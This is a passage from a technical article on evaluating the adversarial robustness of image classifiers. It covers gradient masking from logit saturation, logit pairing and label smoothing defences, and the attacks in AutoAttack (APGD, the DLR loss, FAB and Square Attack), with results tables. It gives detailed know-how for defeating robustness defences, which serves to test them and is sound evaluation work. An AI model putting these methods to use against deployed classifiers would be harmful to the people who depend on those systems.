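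They looked for the cause by working through the last layer's arithmetic for two similar-looking marks. The ResNet gave one mark logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of about 98. The probability of the wrong class should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but it came out as zero, and so did the gradient. The other mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a margin of about 37. Its wrong-class probability was about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and its gradient was not zero. Even at this smaller margin, however, rounding made one of the gradient's two terms inaccurate.

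The practical effect is clear when the same attack runs with two different losses. The researchers used an automatic variant of PGD, first with cross-entropy and then with the plain difference between the two logits. They trained one ResNet on clear bubbles only and another on a set that also included borderline marks. Robust accuracy on clear bubbles was:

| Budget | Clear bubbles only, cross-entropy | Clear bubbles only, logit difference | With borderline marks, cross-entropy | With borderline marks, logit difference |
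|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole image, so an empty bubble can become a filled one. No classifier that recognises both can be robust to that, yet the first ResNet still scored 100% under PGD with cross-entropy loss. The second ResNet's measured accuracy rose as the budget grew from 4 to 32 levels. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does.

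The first ResNet also shows that a zero gradient does not always make the result wrong. At 8/255, the attack using the logit difference as its loss found no adversarial examples either. The two losses gave different results only at larger budgets.

A random start does not reliably fix this. It shifts the image a little, but if the model is just as confident at the new point, the gradient there is also zero. The researchers found zero gradients so often that they expected them to recur after the first step. They suspected that a faster, less precise number format used by Nvidia's graphics processors worsened the problem, though it also occurs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. They did not test 64-bit arithmetic, and none of the classifiers came from an actual voting machine.

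### Logit pairing and rugged surfaces

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a family of defences that keep logits small or similar. PGD overstated the robustness of those models for a reason other than the saturation that large logits cause.

Their main method, adversarial logit pairing, adds a penalty to adversarial training for any difference between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version. As a control, they also tried clean logit pairing, which pairs unaltered training images at random:

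training loss = cross-entropy + λ · average of D(z(x), z(x′))

Here x and x′ are the two images, D measures the difference between their logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The pairs usually come from different classes, so the model must, for example, tell a 3 from an 8 while keeping their logits similar. The penalty produced high accuracy under PGD, which surprised the researchers. They guessed that smaller logits were responsible and tested logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the logits directly. Both methods take little compute, and their best results also relied on adding random noise to the training images.

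Neither method needs adversarial examples during training, so both take far less compute than adversarial training. On MNIST, Kannan and colleagues measured 86.4% robust accuracy for logit squeezing and 93.2% for adversarial training. Their attack used 40 steps of 2.55 pixel levels from one random start, within a perturbation budget of 76.5 levels. They cautioned that they had no proof of robustness and that others might develop stronger attacks.

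Mosbach and colleagues did so within months, using only PGD. The original logit squeezing and clean logit pairing models were not public, so they trained their own. Their squeezed model was not an exact replica, as its accuracy under the default attack was 70.6%, compared with 86.4% for the original. As in the earlier comparison of PGD settings, more and larger steps from 10,000 random starts cut this to 5.0%, while the adversarially trained model lost little accuracy. Accuracy with clean logit pairing also fell, from 62.4% under the default attack to 29.1% with 200 steps of 50 levels and 4.1% with 10,000 random starts.

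The strongest of these attacks can use two million gradient computations on a single image, 50,000 times as many as the default attack, which was enough to reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.0%. Logit squeezing therefore made adversarial examples much harder for PGD to find but removed few of them.

Plots of the loss around test images suggest why. Mosbach and colleagues describe the surfaces of these models as "distorted", with many local maxima. With small steps, PGD climbs the nearest peak and stays there, even if the loss at the top is too low for the image to be misclassified. A step of 50 levels, about two-thirds of the budget, can jump over several peaks.

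Random starts help because each one gives PGD another chance to begin near a high peak. For some images, only a small share of 10,000 starts reached a loss that guarantees an error. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, 100 starts have a 9.5% chance of fooling the model, and 10,000 are almost certain to fool it. On Mądry and colleagues' networks, by contrast, the final losses clustered tightly.

Estimating the gradient instead of computing it exactly did not solve the problem either, because an estimated gradient can also lead an attack to a low local maximum of the loss. Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the loss at random nearby points. One run of SPSA left the squeezed MNIST model with 54.1% accuracy, making it a stronger attack than default PGD but a weaker one than a single run of PGD with large steps.

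The choice of settings can even change which defence looks best. These results use a budget of 16 levels, and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class:

| Dataset and training method | 10 steps of 2 levels, 1 start | 400 steps of 4 levels, 1 start | 400 steps of 4 levels, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
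| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing (Kannan's released model) | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

Adversarial training ranks second on both datasets under the weakest attack but first on both under the strongest. A researcher who ran only the weakest attack would have recommended the less robust model each time.

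Adversarial logit pairing held up better in some of the other tests. On CIFAR-10, a model with pairing but no further adversarial training kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, more than any model with adversarial training alone. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this was real robustness or a loss surface still too distorted for their attack.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested a released model for the full ImageNet in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy when an attacker tried to force a particular wrong class by changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the defenders' code reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, Engstrom and colleagues reduced it to 0.6% and forced the chosen class 98.6% of the time.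 Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their published figure came from other, unreleased models, so the two numbers may not describe the same network.

Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss surface produced by logit pairing was sometimes "bumpier" than an ordinary model's, and lower near the original image. PGD needed more steps to climb it but still reached adversarial examples. Neither group of critics described these surfaces as flat. The word "flattened" fits saturation, where the computed loss is level, but it doesn't fit them.

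### Could label smoothing replace adversarial training?

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, argued that cheap methods of this kind could match adversarial training after all. They began with an approximation. If the logits changed linearly with the image, the smallest l-infinity budget that could turn class y into class i would be

ε = (z_y − zᵢ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zᵢ‖₁

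The numerator is the gap between the logits. The denominator adds up, over all colour values, how much a change of one level can narrow that gap. An attacker needs 4 levels when the gap is 2 and the total slope is 0.5 per level, but 10 levels when the gap is 1 and the total slope is 0.1. A model can therefore become more robust while its logit gap shrinks, if the slopes shrink faster. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training has this effect, and they looked for ways to get it that take less computation.

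One was logit squeezing. The other was label smoothing, which replaces the training target of 100% for the correct class with a softer one:

target = (1 − α) · original target + α / K

for K classes. They went as high as α = 0.95. With ten classes, the target is then 14.5% for the correct class and 9.5% for each of the others, so a model that met it perfectly would have a margin of only about 0.42. On MNIST, either method alone left 0% accuracy under PGD. The combination with random noise in the training images was much more effective.

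On CIFAR-10, a squeezed model with noise kept 52.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a budget of 8, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. It was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 90.5% to 87.3%. Shafahi and colleagues then checked for gradient masking. An attack with no budget limit reduced accuracy to 0%, as it should. PGD with nine random restarts reduced it to 49.9%, and PGD with 1,000 steps reduced it to 40.9%. They also plotted the loss around eight images along two random directions, and the surface did not look convoluted.

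These checks support the claim less than they seem to. The extra steps lowered the model's accuracy by 11 points, to below that of the adversarially trained network, as Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged. On CIFAR-100, going from 7 to 200 steps lowered a squeezed model's accuracy from 37.1% to 26.0%, but an adversarially trained model's only from 20.1% to 16.5%. The squeezed model stayed ahead, though the adversarially trained one had trained against a weak two-step attack.

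The approximation is also weak because it uses the slopes at the original image, so a method that flattens only the immediate surroundings raises the predicted budget without moving the errors any further away. Noise during training spreads the flattening over a wider area, which is why Shafahi and colleagues thought the noise was essential, but it does not guarantee that the flattening covers everything the attacker can reach.

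*Guidance Through Surrogate* replied in 2022 that label smoothing can itself cause gradient masking. It demonstrated this with Mask-AT, a deliberately misleading defence that combines single-step adversarial training, a large random shift before the step, and label smoothing. Without smoothing, PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Increasing only the smoothing raised accuracy under PGD to about 75%.

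They then attacked it with guidance from a second model whose gradients were not masked. Their method follows the target model's gradient, but its loss also rewards changes that push the target's logits towards the second model's. On a larger Mask-AT network for CIFAR-10, 100 steps of PGD left 72.9% accuracy but 50 guided steps left 29.7%, so most of the apparent robustness was false.

They found the same pattern in feature scattering, a published defence that uses label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 68.6% under PGD and 40.9% under the guided attack. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 42.0% and 1.1%.

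Label smoothing did not have this effect in every model. When the researchers added it to Mądry-style training with a multi-step attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.8% under PGD and 44.7% under the guided attack, so there was little masking to expose. They also argue mathematically that smoothing weakens the gradients used in training, which leaves the surface smooth only near the training images. That argument concerns the training signal at the logits and does not determine the slope around a test image. The experiments are stronger evidence, and they point to label smoothing combined with single-step training. They do not directly test the combination of smoothing and noise that Shafahi and colleagues proposed.

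### Which settings help

For an evaluator, the remedy depends on why PGD is failing:

| Cause of failure | Different loss | Larger steps | More steps | More random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Large effect | None | None | Little or none |
| Many low peaks, as with logit squeezing | Small effect | Large effect together with more steps | Large effect together with larger steps | Large effect |
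| Slow climb, as in the released ImageNet model | Not tested | Not tested | Large effect | Not tested |
| Label smoothing with feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | Partial | Partial | Small effect | Not tested separately |

The first row is based on Atzmon's model, for which changing the step size made no difference under cross-entropy. The choice of loss matters much less for squeezed models. In Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST tests, the best squeezed model kept 79.1% accuracy under cross-entropy and 78.4% under the CW loss. Dividing the logits by a constant probably would not help squeezed models either, because the gradient is already large enough to compute and the division leaves the peaks where they are.

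PGD needed several changes at once to expose the weakness of the feature scattering defence. Croce and Hein tested it with 100 steps and five starts. Under cross-entropy, accuracy was 67.4% with steps of a tenth of the perturbation budget and 57.3% with steps of twice the budget. Combining the larger step with the CW loss lowered accuracy to 48.6%, which was still an overestimate, as AutoAttack later lowered it to 36.6%. More steps had little effect on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, *Guidance Through Surrogate* found that increasing the steps from 10 to 100 cut the same defence's accuracy from 60.6% to 25.7%.

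A step of twice the budget can cross the whole permitted range, so most colour values jump between its two ends. Croce and Hein liken the result to an "informed random search". Such a large step suits surfaces whose local slopes are misleading, but it wastes information when the slopes are good. Against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it left accuracy at 46.5%, compared with 44.8% for a step of a quarter of the budget.

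The choice of loss can matter even more. Another CIFAR-10 defence in the comparison kept about 86% accuracy under all six versions of PGD with cross-entropy, but less than 2% under all six with the CW loss. Across the 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness, the version of PGD that was most often the strongest attack left average accuracy at 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with CW.

No single PGD setting was best for every model, so Mosbach and colleagues recommend an exhaustive search over step sizes and numbers of steps, followed by many random restarts. This takes a lot of computation, and the strength of the test depends on the person running it, who is often the person proposing the defence.

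## The gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that the strength of a test would not depend on who ran it. They found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could evaluate their own defences badly, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without tuning. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model. The user supplies only the classifier, the images, the norm and the budget ε.

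The attacks are not tuned, so they have to adjust themselves as they run. Croce and Hein also wanted several different attacks, because most earlier evaluations had relied on PGD or something weaker. They recommend the resulting set as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack use gradients. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a new loss called DLR. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that causes a misclassification, instead of the highest loss. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the class scores.

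### APGD

Croce and Hein saw three faults in ordinary PGD. Its step size is fixed, it does not account for how many steps remain, and it does not adjust when the loss stops rising. APGD's only free setting is the number of steps, which AutoAttack sets to 100.

For an l-infinity budget, each step has two parts:

zₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)) ]

xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + 0.75 · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ]

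The first line is a PGD step of size η. The second takes three-quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move, which is the momentum. Suppose a colour value has just risen by 4 levels and the PGD step would now lower it by 4. The step contributes a fall of 3 and the momentum a rise of 1, so the value falls by 2. Momentum therefore reduces the changes in values that keep switching direction.

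APGD starts with a step size of 2ε. With a budget of 8 levels, that is 16 levels, enough to cross the whole permitted range. At certain checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps, and the intervals then shrink by three percentage points at a time until they reach 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

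APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

At step 22, for example, the first condition holds if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second condition detects cycles. A search that repeatedly climbs for four steps and falls back to its starting point on the fifth raises the loss on 80% of its steps, so the first condition can fail to hold even though the search makes no progress.

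Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps search a smaller area, so they are most useful around the most promising point. If every checkpoint triggers a halving, the step size shrinks from 16 levels to an eighth of a level by step 93. The early part of the run explores the whole region, and the later part refines the best result. The checkpoints scale with the total number of steps, so a longer run explores for longer. With 1,000 steps, the first checkpoint comes at step 220.

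Croce and Hein compared APGD with momentum PGD at seven fixed step sizes on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. APGD reached a higher loss for every number of steps they tried, from 25 to 1,000. PGD's loss levelled off early at most step sizes, and the very small steps that avoided this did no better in the end.

They then gave both methods 100 steps and five starts on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with DLR. The average gains were modest. Compared with the PGD version that was most often strongest, APGD lowered average robust accuracy from 54.8% to 54.0% with cross-entropy and from 50.5% to 48.5% with DLR. Switching APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it more, by about 5.5 points.

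APGD did worse than PGD mainly on models with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD reduced the feature scattering defence's accuracy to 62.0%, while PGD with that constant step reduced it to 57.3%. APGD loses the advantage of large steps when it shrinks them.

### The DLR loss

Cross-entropy can saturate, and the CW loss still grows with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids both problems:

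DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

The maximum is over the wrong classes i, and π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin, so the loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the image. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0.

Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog, 1 for truck and 0 for ship. The margin is 2 and the gap between the first and third logits is 4, so the DLR loss is −0.5. The table shows the effect of adding 10 to every logit or multiplying every logit by 100, neither of which changes the model's answers.

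| Logits | Cross-entropy | CW loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.149 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 15, 13, 11, 10 | 0.149 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100, 0 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic | −200 | −0.5 |

An added constant cancels in each difference, and a multiplier cancels in the ratio. Rescaling changes cross-entropy, but the shift does not. In the last row the margin is 200, so the computed gradient of cross-entropy is also zero.

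The denominator also affects where the search goes. If the truck logit falls from 1 to 0 while the cat and dog logits stay the same, the loss rises from −0.5 to −0.4. DLR therefore favours images where the logit of one wrong class is close to that of the correct class and the other logits are much lower.

### Attacking nine classes in turn

An untargeted attack pushes towards whichever wrong class is currently ahead, and that class may not be the easiest to reach. A targeted attack picks one wrong class t and pushes towards it:

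Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2)

The new denominator prevents the gradient from being zero when the attacker targets the third-ranked class. If the attacker targeted "truck" in the example with the old denominator, the loss would be −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1. It would stay at −1 as long as "cat" ranked first and "truck" third, whatever their logits, so its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth logits in the denominator makes the loss −4/4.5, or about −0.89, and lets it change as the truck logit rises.

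AutoAttack runs targeted APGD against the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. Any wrong answer counts as a success, even if it is not the target. On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class.

The targeted loss uses four logits, so it needs a dataset with at least four classes, while the untargeted loss needs at least three. Neither is defined for two classes, but an attacker can still use the plain difference between the logits, the loss that exposed the ballot classifiers.

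Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs of APGD-DLR with five untargeted ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models, by up to 12.5 points, though some of that difference may come from the four extra runs. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually stronger. In August 2020, they made the targeted versions of APGD-DLR and FAB standard in AutoAttack, so earlier results labelled "AutoAttack" may come from a different set of attacks.

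On models without severe masking, the choice between these versions matters much less. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) tested a robust CIFAR-10 network that classified 92.44% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 70.28% under APGD with cross-entropy, 68.23% under untargeted APGD-DLR and 67.29% under the targeted version. Each untargeted attack took about 275 seconds, while the targeted one took 1,938 seconds.

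Their own attack begins with cross-entropy, spends a few steps pushing the image away from a low-ranked class, and then switches to DLR. It reduced robust accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds, so a single run with a better start gave much of the benefit of nine targets. The order of the losses mattered, since a simpler hybrid that began with DLR and switched to cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 69.55%.

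### FAB

PGD and APGD search the permitted region for inputs with a high loss. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Within AutoAttack, FAB succeeds if that change fits the budget.

The smallest change ends at the decision boundary, where the correct class and a wrong class have equal logits. FAB estimates how far away this boundary is by assuming that the logits change linearly. For the l-infinity norm, the estimated distance to wrong class i is

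|zᵢ − z_y| / ‖∇zᵢ − ∇z_y‖₁

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues computed the same ratio only at the original image. FAB recomputes it at each new image. One round of the original, untargeted version works like this:

1. Estimate the distance to every wrong class and choose the nearest.
2. Treat that class's boundary as flat. Find the point on it nearest to the current image and the point on it nearest to the original image, keeping all colour values between 0 and 255.
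3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, with at most 10% of the weight on the second, and overshoot by 5% to help cross the real boundary.
4. If the model now errs, save the image if it is the closest error so far. Then move a tenth of the way back towards the original.

Unlike DeepFool, an older attack that also treats the boundary as flat but stops at the first error it finds, FAB is pulled towards the original. It steps back after each error, so it can follow the boundary to an error closer to the original. After the last round, it makes three adjustments along the line between the original and the best adversarial example to make the change smaller still.

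FAB has no step size to tune, and shifting or rescaling the logits does not affect it. Multiplying every logit by 100, for example, multiplies both parts of the ratio by 100, so the ratio stays the same. A single run also gives a distance for each image, so a researcher can calculate robust accuracy at any budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each budget.

With 100 starts for each attack, average robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under l-infinity budgets was 45.5% for FAB and 46.1% for PGD with cross-entropy. Under l-2 budgets the gap was much wider, with 35.6% for FAB and 44.9% for PGD. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger under both norms.

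FAB uses the gradient's direction and ignores its length, so it is unaffected by masking caused by the scale of the logits, but a misleading direction still gives it a misleading boundary. Croce and Hein's claim that FAB "does not suffer from gradient masking" is therefore too strong. In their later evaluation, FAB found no adversarial examples for Xiao and colleagues' defence, whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes. FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, while AutoAttack as a whole reduced it to 18.50%.

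The untargeted version also needs the gradient of every logit, which takes a lot of computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version that uses the boundary with one chosen class at a time. As with APGD, it tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

### Classes that the shortlist misses

When there are hundreds of classes, a shortlist of nine can leave out the class that is easiest to reach. Ranking classes by score accounts for the size of the logit gap but not for how fast an attacker can close it. For example, a class whose logit is 2 behind needs a change of 10 levels if the gap closes by 0.2 per level, while a class that is 4 behind needs only 4 levels if the gap closes by 1 per level.

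In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) instead rank the classes by the ratio of gap to slope. Their attack computes this ratio once, at the original image, for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, then runs targeted APGD against the best nine. They show two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed and their attack succeeded by targeting classes that ranked only 18th and 52nd by score.

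In tests on robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, the new attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack had succeeded on, and on some others. The gradients on those extra images were good enough for APGD to succeed, so AutoAttack can overstate robustness even when the gradients aren't masked.

### The standard sequence

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in a fixed order. The first attack runs on the images that the model classifies correctly, and each later attack runs only on the images on which all earlier attacks failed.

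Melamed and colleagues calculated the compute requirements below for an image that remains correctly classified throughout the attacks. A forward pass computes the logits, and a backward pass computes a gradient.

| Order | Attack | Runs per image | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD with cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | Targeted APGD-DLR | 9 runs of 100 steps | 900 | 900 |
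| 3 | Targeted FAB | 9 runs of 100 steps | 1,827 | 900 |
| 4 | Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |

The total is 9,727 passes. An image on which the first attack succeeds needs only about 200, so testing a fragile model takes much less computation than testing a robust one.

In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured how much each stage adds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For one robust network at 8/255, the success rate was 28.6% after the first attack and 32.2% after the second. The rate did not rise after that, although the average number of passes per image went from 1,440 to 6,683. Results for two other robust models were similar, and FAB never added more than about 0.1 points. It also added nothing on a fourth model, whose defence relied on obfuscated gradients.

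On that evidence, an evaluator who already knows that a model's gradients are sound could stop after the two APGD attacks. But FAB was tested only on images on which both versions of APGD had failed, so these figures do not measure its strength on its own. It has been useful against some other defences. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, one model from a 2019 defence by Wang and Zhang kept 33.61% accuracy under targeted APGD-DLR, 31.19% under FAB and 29.35% under the full set, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

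For users with more compute, a version called AutoAttack+ adds untargeted APGD-DLR and untargeted FAB, and runs each untargeted gradient attack from five starting points.

### Models with random outputs

AutoAttack has a separate version for classifiers that make random choices. It contains only APGD with cross-entropy and untargeted APGD-DLR. Both attacks use expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging the gradient over 20 computations at each step.

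Croce and Hein left out FAB because it returns images on or very near the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct answer. By contrast, an attack that uses cross-entropy can keep increasing the loss after the first error by lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, so the error is more likely to recur on another random draw.

In nine evaluations of randomised defences from three papers, robust accuracy was always lower than published, and by more than 10 points in seven of them. One defence fell from a published 40.8% to 18.2%. APGD with cross-entropy was the strongest single attack in all nine.

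Croce and Hein also adapted Square Attack to random outputs by accepting a change only if it helped on average over 20 forward passes. They report a result for this adaptation in only one of the nine evaluations. The released version of AutoAttack for randomised models omits Square Attack, so it provides no gradient-free check, and averaging does not correct gradients that are misleading for reasons other than randomness.

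The standard version has a different problem on randomised models. *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from a single evaluation. If the model errs once by chance, AutoAttack stops attacking the image without looking for a change that would fool the model reliably. The model may then classify the saved image correctly when it is tested again.

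### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein ran the standard attacks on 49 deterministic models from recent papers on defences, 43 of them trained for l-infinity robustness and six for l-2. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one model. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Some of the published figures came from subsets of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models, so differences of a point or two mean little.

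In the exception, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%, compared with the published 52.81%. The published figure came from PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

Most adversarially trained models lost less than six points under AutoAttack. The largest losses were concentrated among defences that PGD had trouble attacking, and they changed the ranking. Adversarial Interpolation had a published accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model. AutoAttack reduced these figures to 36.45% and 44.04%, respectively.

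Used alone, targeted APGD-DLR would have improved on 45 of the 49 published figures, FAB on 39 and APGD with cross-entropy on 21. Averages and counts can hide severe failures, however, so Croce and Hein also looked for the model on which each attack fell furthest short of the best single attack. In their main results, these were:

| Attack | Defence | Accuracy under this attack | Accuracy under the best single attack | Shortfall |
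|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | 32.34% | 20.44% | Under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | 79.28% | 20.44% | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Chan and colleagues, 2020 | 71.43% | 0.53% | 71 points |

The figure for Square Attack excludes an even larger failure in the additional results. Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy on an ensemble defence that Pang and colleagues published in 2019, tested at a budget of 0.02, while targeted APGD-DLR left 0.01%.

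Targeted APGD-DLR was clearly the most reliable attack, but for each of the four there was at least one model on which another did much better. Comparing the attacks with each other can't reveal any adversarial examples that all four miss. For one MNIST model, a mathematical proof provided an independent check. It guaranteed at least 93.32% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack left 93.96%, so AutoAttack's figure was at most 0.64 percentage points too high.

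### When a different loss is enough

The 89-point failure came from a CIFAR-10 model that Pang and colleagues had trained with a replacement for cross-entropy. The model classified 93.52% of unaltered images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 89.48%, which would have made it by far the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the evaluation. Targeted APGD-DLR and targeted FAB each reduced its accuracy to 0.00%.

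The two APGD attacks use different losses, and one makes a single run while the other makes nine. Croce and Hein's comparison of PGD versions removes the difference in runs, because every version had 100 steps and five starts. One defence in that comparison kept about 86% accuracy under all six versions with cross-entropy, but less than 2% with the CW loss and between 0.5% and 2.1% with untargeted DLR. Reducing its accuracy this far required neither a targeted attack nor an adaptive step size.

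Even cross-entropy worked much better once the logits were smaller. In the paper on FAB, Croce and Hein attacked the same network with PGD and measured 90.2% accuracy. They then divided the logits by a million, which avoided saturation and gave PGD informative gradients. PGD reduced accuracy to 12.9% with steps of a tenth of the budget and to 2.5% with steps of half the budget. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without any rescaling.

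Pang and colleagues had noticed that PGD did poorly with cross-entropy, so they attacked their model with its training loss instead. They published the resulting figure of 31.4%, which was much closer to the true value than 89% but still more than 31 points too high. An evaluator could have exposed the whole error using ordinary PGD with a better loss, without a black-box attack.

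## Square Attack: searching without gradients

Square Attack, the last of the four attacks in AutoAttack, never computes a gradient. It makes a random change to the image, queries the classifier for its class scores, and keeps the change if the margin falls. This is random search, an optimisation method from 1963. In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues made it fast enough to compete with gradient-based attacks by choosing random changes that suit image classifiers.

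### The algorithm

For an l-infinity budget ε, the attack works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by ε at random.
2. Pick a square of a given size at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, draw a plus or a minus, and set the change to +ε or −ε throughout the square.
4. Query the classifier and compute the margin. Keep the new image if its margin is lower than the best so far. Otherwise discard it.
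5. Repeat from step 2, with smaller squares as the run goes on, until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

Step 3 adds or subtracts 2ε and then cuts the result back to the permitted range. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and a red value of 100 has become 92 under its stripe. If the square's red sign is plus, the value goes to 92 + 16 = 108, and if it is minus, the value goes to 76 and is cut back to 92. The value is therefore always 92 or 108. A value close to 0 or 255 stops at that limit instead. Andriushchenko and colleagues restricted the search to these extremes because successful l-infinity attacks usually change every value by the full budget.

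Suppose the margin on a picture of a cat is 2.0 and the stripes lower it to 1.6. The first square raises it to 1.8, so the attack discards that square. The second lowers it to 1.1, so the attack keeps it. Later squares overwrite parts of earlier ones. After perhaps 60 queries, a square brings the margin to −0.1, the classifier outputs "dog", and the attack stops.

### How fast the squares shrink

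The attack's main setting is p, the share of the image's pixels that the first squares cover. On an image w pixels wide, the side of the square is √(p · w²), rounded to a whole number. AutoAttack starts with p = 0.8, which gives a side of √819.2, or about 29 pixels, on a 32 × 32 image.

In the original design, p halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 of 10,000 queries, and a user with a different query limit rescales these points. AutoAttack allows only 5,000 queries, but Croce and Hein kept the 10,000-query schedule without rescaling it:

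| Queries | Share of pixels, p | Side of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 80% | 29 |
| 11–50 | 40% | 20 |
| 51–200 | 20% | 14 |
| 201–1,000 | 10% | 10 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 5% | 7 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 2.5% | 5 |
| 4,001–5,000 | 1.25% | 4 |

AutoAttack's version does not rescale the schedule, so it spends longer on coarse changes and never reaches the finest ones. With rescaling, the halvings would come twice as early and the run would end with squares of side 2.

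A square of side 29 has only 16 possible positions and eight combinations of signs, which gives 128 possible changes. A square of side 4 has 841 positions and 6,728 possible changes, each of which alters at most 16 pixels. Some queries achieve nothing, because where an earlier, larger square has made an area uniform, one draw in eight repeats the signs already there.

The attack library Torchattacks halves p once more, after query 500. Without rescaling, its squares would have a side of 3 by the end of 5,000 queries. The library also rescales the schedule by default, so running its Square Attack with default settings differs slightly from running AutoAttack's version.

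None of these schedules is optimal. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) replaced the fixed schedule with a small neural network that sets each square's size from the number of queries so far and the share of recent changes that helped. A second small network chooses the colours. Both were trained on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, using its gradients, and then used to attack other models without gradients. Compared with the two hand-made schedules, this lowered measured robust accuracy by up to 5.6% on CIFAR-10 models. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, the improvement over the original schedule was up to 20%. If Square Attack fails on an image, the same kind of search with better-chosen squares may therefore still succeed.

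### Why masked gradients do less harm

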